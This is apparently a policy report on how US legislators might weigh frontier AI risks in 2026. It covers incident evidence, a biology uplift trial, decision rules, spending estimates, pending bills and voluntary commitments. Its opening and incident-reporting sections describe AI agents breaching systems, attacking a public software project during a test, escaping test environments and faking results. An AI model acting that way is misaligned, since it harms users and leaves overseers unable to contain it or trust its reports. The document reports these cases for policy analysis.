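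How often this happens depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as its four, but most of that activity had no route to the internet. In AISI's test, about one Mythos 5 run in five went wrong, but this was a single hard test with the safeguards off. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary internal work with broad access, which is the rate a legislator would most like to know.

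None of the three cases came near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but they are evidence about Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control: ability, tendency and opportunity. The OpenAI incident demonstrated the ability. All three cases showed some tendency, though a narrow one tied to finishing a task, and human mistakes or decisions created much of the opportunity. The runs ended once staff noticed and intervened, so nobody has yet seen the final step, in which people try to stop a system and can't. A reasonable legislator should now consider loss of control more plausible than it seemed in early 2026, but nobody can say by how much.

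### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The best public experiment on biological risk suggests that AI models do not turn novices into capable virologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off. If the models made novices capable, the second group should have done much better.

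AI did not raise the completion rate for the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The completion rates are a useful check on conclusions drawn from written tests, such as the virology test on which an OpenAI model beat most experts.

However, with only nine successes in total, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers' range of plausible effects runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, though it remained possible that AI had no effect.

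The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested novices, so it provides little evidence of how much a 2026 model could help a trained biologist. Legislators can treat it as good evidence against the claim that any amateur with a 2025 chatbot could make a virus, but they would need to see it repeated with newer models before relying on it for much more.

### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

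Since the evidence doesn't settle the matter, legislators need a rule for acting without certainty. Governments usually use expected value. An analyst multiplies the harm by its probability, works out how much a policy would reduce that figure, and compares the reduction with the policy's cost. Under this rule, a small chance of a huge loss can count as much as a large chance of a moderate one. The rule is weak here because estimates of the probability differ more than tenfold.

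The precautionary principle was designed for cases like this. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. A strong version applied to frontier AI would forbid developers from training a new model until they had shown that it was safe.

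The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too. Blocking an AI model might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a medicine or leave defenders without a tool for finding software flaws. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both allowing the model and blocking it. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, under which governments would give special weight to catastrophic outcomes even when they are unlikely. If nobody can assign meaningful probabilities, it can make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, provided that doing so doesn't require giving up too much or create a comparable danger.

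This approach seems to suit frontier AI better than either alternative, because it doesn't require a probability nobody has and still considers a rule's downsides. It leaves much room for disagreement, however. For example, someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will think a pause has a terrible worst case too.

Economists add that it is worth making sacrifices to keep options open when a mistake would be permanent. A legislature that waits a year before allowing something can still allow it later with better information, but it can't reverse an extinction or recall published model weights. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that the best policy can be to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. The same reasoning counts against rules whose effects are hard to undo, such as driving a research community abroad. Legislatures therefore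 have reason to prefer measures they can easily tighten or relax.

### How much safety is worth

Jones's paper shows how an expected-value argument works. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. They derive such figures from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so by this standard the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk.

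The $100,000 is a one-off sum. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over that time comes to roughly 5–10% of income each year. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any theory about obligations to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes.

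But the $100,000 figure is the value of removing the whole risk, and no one knows how to do that. Jones therefore models spending that removes only part of it. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and even unlimited spending could remove only half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

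| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 10% of the risk | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |

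The zeros appear because spending is only worthwhile if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, it buys about three dollars' worth in the baseline, so it stops being worth spending if either the risk or the effectiveness of spending falls below about a third of its baseline value. The break-even risk is therefore roughly 0.3% over the decade. The researchers' median of 5% or 10% is far above that. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the rest of the century, so their risk for the decade is probably below the break-even level. Much of the public argument about AI risk is between people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that level.

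How well spending reduces the risk matters as much as how likely the risk is, but people argue about it far less. Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the assumptions at random, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) goes further, concluding that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even at the lowest risk estimates found among AI experts. That figure assumes the spending guarantees the good outcome, which may explain much of the difference.

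*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work of this kind for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have any incentive to. Another reason for caution is that Jones's paper concerns spending on risk reduction, and a legislator can't assume that a reporting duty or a licence would reduce risk as much for the same cost.

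The numbers are so large that legislators could use them to justify almost any law. Multiplying $100,000 by about 340 million Americans gives $34 trillion. A law that removed one-thousandth of a 1% risk would then be worth $34 billion, far more than most proposed laws would cost. The sponsor of a bad law could make the same argument. The calculation is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it gives very little help in choosing between bills until someone can estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

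### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding when to act. If legislators wait for proof of a danger, the harm may come first, but if they act on weak evidence, they may impose a rule that is useless or makes matters worse.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's first major frontier AI bill. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

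Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report argued that evidence should include modelling, simulation and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already occurred. It noted that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. It also described how tobacco and fossil fuel companies had information the public lacked about the dangers of their products. Its main proposals were disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Several of these became part of SB 53 three months later, so the law produces some of the evidence that legislators need to judge the risks.

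In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much evidence governments should need before regulating AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They noted that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and proposed 15 policy goals to help governments find, share and act on evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave more weight to the danger of regulating on speculation. They wanted credible evidence to guide policy, but also wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release and legal protection for independent researchers.

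Both groups would have governments start by collecting information, so they are closer than the titles suggest. They differ over what to do about a risk while the information is still missing. Casper and colleagues argue that weak regulation may itself cause the lack of evidence, because companies control access to their models. The Hugging Face investigation gives them some support. METR and Redwood Research had unusually good access to the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, although the first warning signs dated from May. The biology trial supports Bommasani and colleagues, because it tested a frightening claim fairly and weakened it.

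The harm from acting too early or too late depends on the measure. If a legislature imposes a reporting duty too early, companies lose some staff time and an agency receives reports it doesn't need. If it halts development too early, it may delay treatments that would have saved lives. Jones notes that in his earlier work, fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if the technology also reduced mortality. Besides risking catastrophe, acting too late can lead to poorly considered laws, because legislatures tend to write laws hurriedly after a disaster, when they are least likely to weigh the drawbacks.

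### The case against acting on worst cases

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against basing policy on worst-case scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventing a capability is much quicker than putting it to use. Businesses, hospitals and governments take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, and they move slowest where errors are dangerous, so society should have time to see problems and respond. They think policies built on fear of superintelligence could do damage if the fear is wrong. Restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

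Slow adoption gives little protection, though, against events inside an AI company. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, before any customer had adopted anything. Even so, the ordinary caution that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend did much to limit the harm in 2026, as when a software maintainer refused suspicious code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan modified the argument. They call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence, and now disagree with advocates of frontier AI laws mostly about which measures to choose.

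A second group of critics says that focusing on worst cases distracts from the people AI is already hurting. Experiments have found no such effect on the public, but it could still occur in a legislature with limited time. The critics also object on moral grounds, because victims of present harms tend to have less influence than the people who worry about superintelligence. The best reply is to choose measures that address both present harms and catastrophes. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and competent government testers help with fraud and manipulation as well as with catastrophes. If a bill addresses only catastrophes, the critics are right to ask which other measures it displaced.

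Supporters of rapid development argue that because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, a rule that slows American companies could leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a rival government without reducing the danger. This is a serious objection to a unilateral halt, but a weak one to rules that take developers little time. Some safety rules would protect an American lead, because a company that can't keep its own models out of its research systems is unlikely to keep foreign spies out. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

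Finally, sceptics suspect that fear benefits the companies already in the lead. Executives who describe their product as dangerous also advertise how powerful it is, and a large company can afford a compliance department that a start-up can't. OpenAI favoured licensing in 2023, when it was ahead. In 2026 Anthropic cited its own models' misconduct as a reason to support a coordinated approach to the pace of frontier development. Legislators should discount what companies say about themselves, but the evidence no longer comes only from them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and a government institute caught Mythos 5 attacking a public software project. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if strict safety rules simply benefit them. Legislators can best use the suspicion when drafting rules, as a reason to exempt small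 developers and to be wary of licences.

### Measures worth having even if the risk is small

Some measures make sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.1%. They cost little, a legislature can repeal them without lasting damage, and they either reduce ordinary harms or produce evidence for the next decision.

Incident reporting meets these conditions best. Thallam, who thinks the 2026 failures came mostly from bad engineering, still suggests that Congress could create a reporting system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.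 A legislature could also bar the company under investigation from choosing which weeks the investigators see.

Security standards for AI companies' internal tests are almost as easy to defend. Effective isolation, and monitoring that alerts someone while a test is running, would have prevented or shortened most of the 2026 incidents. They also protect against theft by criminals and foreign governments, a risk widely accepted as real. But detailed technical standards go out of date quickly, so a statute would do better to require a result, such as prompt detection, than a particular method.

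Government needs people who can test models and understand the results. AISI found the Mythos 5 attack because it had such people, though it also made mistakes that other testers can now avoid. A legislature could pay for repeated trials like the one in biology, using current models and participants with some training. The models Hong and colleagues used were out of date before their paper appeared, but a standing programme could report every year.

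Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and would matter most when a company's staff see warning signs that its leaders don't act on. Basic cybersecurity in hospitals, utilities and software projects limits the damage from an attack, whether a person or an AI system is behind it. Checks by suppliers of dangerous biological materials also help in both cases.

Licensing, limits on training and bans don't belong on this list. They would do much more harm than the listed measures if the danger turned out to be small, and some would be hard to reverse. A legislator who puts the risk near the superforecasters' figure has good reason to vote against them for now. One who finds a 5% risk credible has a strong case for going further, but would still have to show that the particular restriction works.

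## Turning ethical principles into legislative proposals

Since 2023, lawmakers have used "responsible development" to mean different things. At first the term covered jobs, copyright, elections, bias and children as well as weapons. By the end of 2026, the leading federal bills on frontier AI dealt almost entirely with catastrophes. These bills were also much more specific, because their sponsors had begun to turn principles into duties that someone could check.

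### The frameworks of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced his SAFE Innovation Framework in June 2023. It had five principles.

- **Security** meant protecting the country against adversaries' use of AI, and protecting workers who might lose their jobs to it.
- **Accountability** covered misinformation, bias, copyright and legal liability.
- **Foundations** meant that AI should reflect democratic values, with particular attention to elections.
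- **Explain** meant working out what developers should tell the government and the public about their systems.
- **Innovation** meant keeping the United States ahead in the technology.

Schumer's framework listed topics for discussion without specifying who would have to do what. He followed it with nine closed "insight forums" for executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, came much closer to a law that September. Their framework also had five parts.

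- **Licensing:** developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. A licence could depend on testing, risk management and incident reporting.
- **Legal accountability:** the oversight body could take companies to court, and so could people whom AI had harmed. AI companies would not get the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 law, gives websites for what their users post.
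- **National security:** export controls would keep advanced models and chips from adversaries.
- **Transparency:** developers would disclose their models' training data, accuracy and limits, and people would learn when they were dealing with an AI system.
- **Protection of consumers and children:** people would control how companies used their personal data, and could ask for a human to review an AI decision that went against them.

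On transparency, Schumer asked what the public needed to know, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requirements specific enough to write into a bill.

### How the meaning narrowed

In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. It kept most of the 2023 subjects, but its firmest commitment was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On most risks, the senators asked Senate committees to consider legislation. Civil society groups responded in a "shadow report", where they argued that the roadmap offered industry a lot of money but gave the public few enforceable protections.

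A month before the roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed a narrower, stricter framework. It dealt with extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and left out bias, jobs and copyright. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, build in safeguards against these risks, and obtain a licence before release. The group introduced a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

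The bills of late 2026 resemble the Romney group's framework far more than Schumer's. But federal policy first moved in the opposite direction. According to CSIS, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's emphasis on safety with the aim of winning an AI race against China. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that in March 2026 the White House was still telling Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." By early June, President Trump had signed an executive order that signalled closer oversight of the most powerful models.

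Loss of control and the speed of development were marginal issues in 2024 but then became central. Loss of control was not among the Romney group's four risks, but it became hard to ignore after the incidents of that summer. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow down. Lawmakers who had asked whether companies tested their models began to ask how fast companies should build new ones.

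### Writing a duty that someone can check

To turn a principle into a duty, a statute has to specify who must do what and by when, and give someone the means to check. Section 2 of Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes AI's opportunities and risks but imposes no duties. Section 4 requires developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that deploys a system without complying faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

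The bill only requires companies to take part in the tests, and an inspector could easily check whether they had. It sets no pass mark, so a developer could legally release a model that did badly. The sponsors may have intended this, since the programme's stated purpose is to gather evidence for a later, permanent system. A legislator who wants a testing duty to keep dangerous models off the market would need to add a clause.

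Drafters also have to choose between rules and standards. A rule settles the details in advance, as SB 53 does with its deadlines for incident reports. A standard, such as "take reasonable care," leaves a court or agency to decide later what the law required. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form. Incident reporting seems to fit, but safeguards for a new kind of model don't, because nobody can list the right ones in advance.

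According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft bill that a group of senators was negotiating in September 2026 would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That standard wouldn't go out of date quickly, but a developer might not know whether it had done enough until a dispute arose, and a court's judgment after a catastrophe would come too late to help. The senators also planned to let the government block unsafe models before release, which would partly solve this problem.

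The table shows how five common principles might translate into duties.

| Principle | Legal duty | Evidence of compliance | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Assess each model for named dangers and reduce any risk above a set level | Test results, and records of decisions made under the safety framework | The company sets the level itself, or the model behaves differently outside the test |
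| Accountability | Make someone answerable, report incidents and pay for harm | Incident reports, signed statements, findings by courts or regulators | The company learns of the harm late, or the penalty is too small to matter |
| Transparency | Publish specified facts about each model | Reports that an outsider can compare with internal records | Reports are vague, or leave out the important parts as trade secrets |
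| Human oversight | Have a qualified person approve certain actions, with power to stop them | Approval logs, the share of work nobody reviewed, shutdown drills | The person approves work without understanding it |
| Fairness | Compare results between groups and correct unjustified gaps | Selection rates for each group, complaints | Companies decide that the law doesn't apply to them |

New York City's experience shows that a good measure of fairness isn't enough, even though fairness looks like the easiest of these principles to measure. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 60% of men and 42% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7.

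*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City requires of automated hiring tools and found only 18. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The city also set no minimum ratio between different groups' selection rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

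People agree that humans should oversee AI, but there is no settled way to measure that oversight. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a step towards one. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that federal evaluators could ask companies to estimate how much AI-driven development work they complete without human review. Regulators could track that figure over time, though it wouldn't show whether reviewers had understood the work.

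The hardest question about safety is who decides what is safe enough. SB 53 largely lets each company choose its own commitments, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked that government set the standards instead. That would remove the incentive to promise little, but government would need more expertise.

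A law's effects also depend on how it is implemented. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The proposals before Congress

Congress had enacted none of the proposals below by early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

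| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status, December 2026 | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee | Compulsory federal testing programme |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft; its frontier AI part became the FRONTIER Act | National rules for frontier developers, plus research, workforce and education measures |
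| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The same six members | 23 July 2026 | Introduced | One national standard for transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Late 2026 | Released without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Outside verification and a power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Lieu (D) and House members of both parties | 2026, after the OpenAI breach | Introduced | A means of shutting down dangerous AI |
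| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Reps. Whitesides (D) and Harrigan (R) | August 2026 | Introduced | Federal tracking of how far AI does AI research |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Reported September 2026 | Under negotiation when reported; no text published then | Duty of care and a power to block releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Safety standards set by government and tested by its own evaluators |
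| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Announced for introduction that day | A licence before release |

The debate moved quickly across the three House texts that Trahan worked on. The Great American AI Act covered many subjects, including a temporary override of state law that Roll Call put in its headline, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill kept the frontier AI provisions and dropped most of the rest. One commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it "still a visibility bill at heart," because it mainly helped government see what developers were doing. Trahan's later version no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes it as still the least prescriptive of the three major bills, with no binding federal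 safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the first bill to address the pace of development directly, because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, described the aim more modestly in a joint statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. She said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before wide release.

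Schiff's bill developed an idea he had praised in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

Powerful negotiators worked on the Senate draft, but progress was slow. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the draft was a long way from a deal, and they expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to pass that year. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators had already blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

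Some places already have laws in force or on the books:

- **California's SB 53** (2025) requires safety frameworks and incident reports.
- **New York's RAISE Act** (2025) imposes similar duties.
- **Illinois's SB 315** (2026) adds independent audits.
- **The EU's AI Act** (2024) has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

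### Narrow bills and broad ones

Sponsors deliberately narrowed the federal bills. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) explains that attempts at comprehensive regulation had repeatedly met political obstacles. Obernolte and Trahan therefore concentrated on developers of frontier models and left out most deployers, the businesses that use AI. Zweifel-Keegan adds a partisan reason. A bipartisan House task force had discussed discrimination in its 2024 report, but the subject later "became anathema to Republican regulators." The Great American AI Act also omitted copyright and left children's safety to other bills.

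Critics such as the sociologist Alondra Nelson think a focus on catastrophe is too narrow. Nelson led the White House work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding document with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The current frontier bills deal mainly with the first. Congress might pass one narrow law, consider AI dealt with, and not return to discrimination for years. Such a law would also leave out the immediate harms that worry people most.

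Supporters of narrow bills can reply that federal law already forbids employers and lenders to discriminate, whether or not they use software. A frontier developer also has limited control over how an employer uses its model, and testing the model alone may reveal little about bias in a particular company's hiring. These are good reasons to put the duties in different laws.

Existing law gives limited protection against biased software. Such software often causes what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. States have also had difficulty with broad laws. Colorado passed one against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

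The main argument for leaving discrimination out is that legislators would not otherwise reach agreement. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could pass. The bill did attract three members from each party.

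Agreement didn't go much further, though. Industry, civil society and labour groups had already opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues counted only one bipartisan bill among the three major ones, and it had a single Republican sponsor. All three were narrow. Leaving out discrimination has probably been necessary to win Republican votes, but it clearly hasn't been enough.

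The sharper dispute has been over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the Great American AI Act's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it for overriding state safeguards. Adam Thierer, who favours a single set of national rules, argued that any compromise would require Democrats to accept some preemption.

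Some Democrats want to combine the two agendas. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for addressing catastrophic risks "and other AI harms," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders instead asked for frontier safeguards as a minimum and treated measures such as chatbot protections for children as further work, although its members include Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which work on much more than catastrophic risk.

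That second approach seems more likely to produce a law, as long as the narrow bill doesn't block broader ones. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft largely preserved state authority over how people use AI. A state could still have banned employers from using a biased hiring tool, but it might not have been able to make the developer test for bias during training, because the draft overrode state laws aimed at development. The July FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by limiting its national standard to transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk.

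## Choosing between voluntary commitments and binding law

While Congress debated these bills, the federal government relied on voluntary commitments. By December 2026, six AI companies had agreed with the White House to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and have board committees oversee the results, though no federal statute required them to. Legislators who want a binding law can best judge what it would add by examining the record of earlier commitments.

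### Why a company would keep its word

Companies make voluntary commitments partly for the sake of their reputation. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explaining the latest agreement as a way to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology. But reputation only encourages good behaviour that outsiders can see. Customers notice when a model gives bad answers, but they can't tell whether the company guards its weights properly.

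Companies may also behave well to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. This incentive lasts only as long as a law seems likely.

Government can also reward companies that cooperate. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer faces no penalty for staying out of the federal review scheme set up in 2026, but may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Companies also know that the government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models that June.

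### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

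In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no tests. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

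| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Of the eight full commitments, labelling scored highest and protecting model weights lowest. The other rows, apart from rewards for outsiders, are single tests within a commitment. The labelling score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks anyway, though the rest still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights.

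The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was mainly about publishing. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason to say little about how. The 17% is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promise than that companies broke it. But secrecy can't fully explain the low score, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on the same item.

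The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Research on another industry offers a better comparison. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a voluntary environmental programme that American chemical companies had started after the Bhopal disaster. They found no evidence that its members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they were slower. At that time the programme had no outside checks or real sanctions.

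At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level at which a risk became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one.

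Even when a company had published a framework, it could be hard to tell whether the company was keeping its commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments set no deadline for such reports, so the dispute could not be settled.

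### The American arrangements of 2026

Companies next promised to give the government access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The label is based on cyber capabilities,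 so a model that was dangerous only because it could help with a biological weapon would not qualify.

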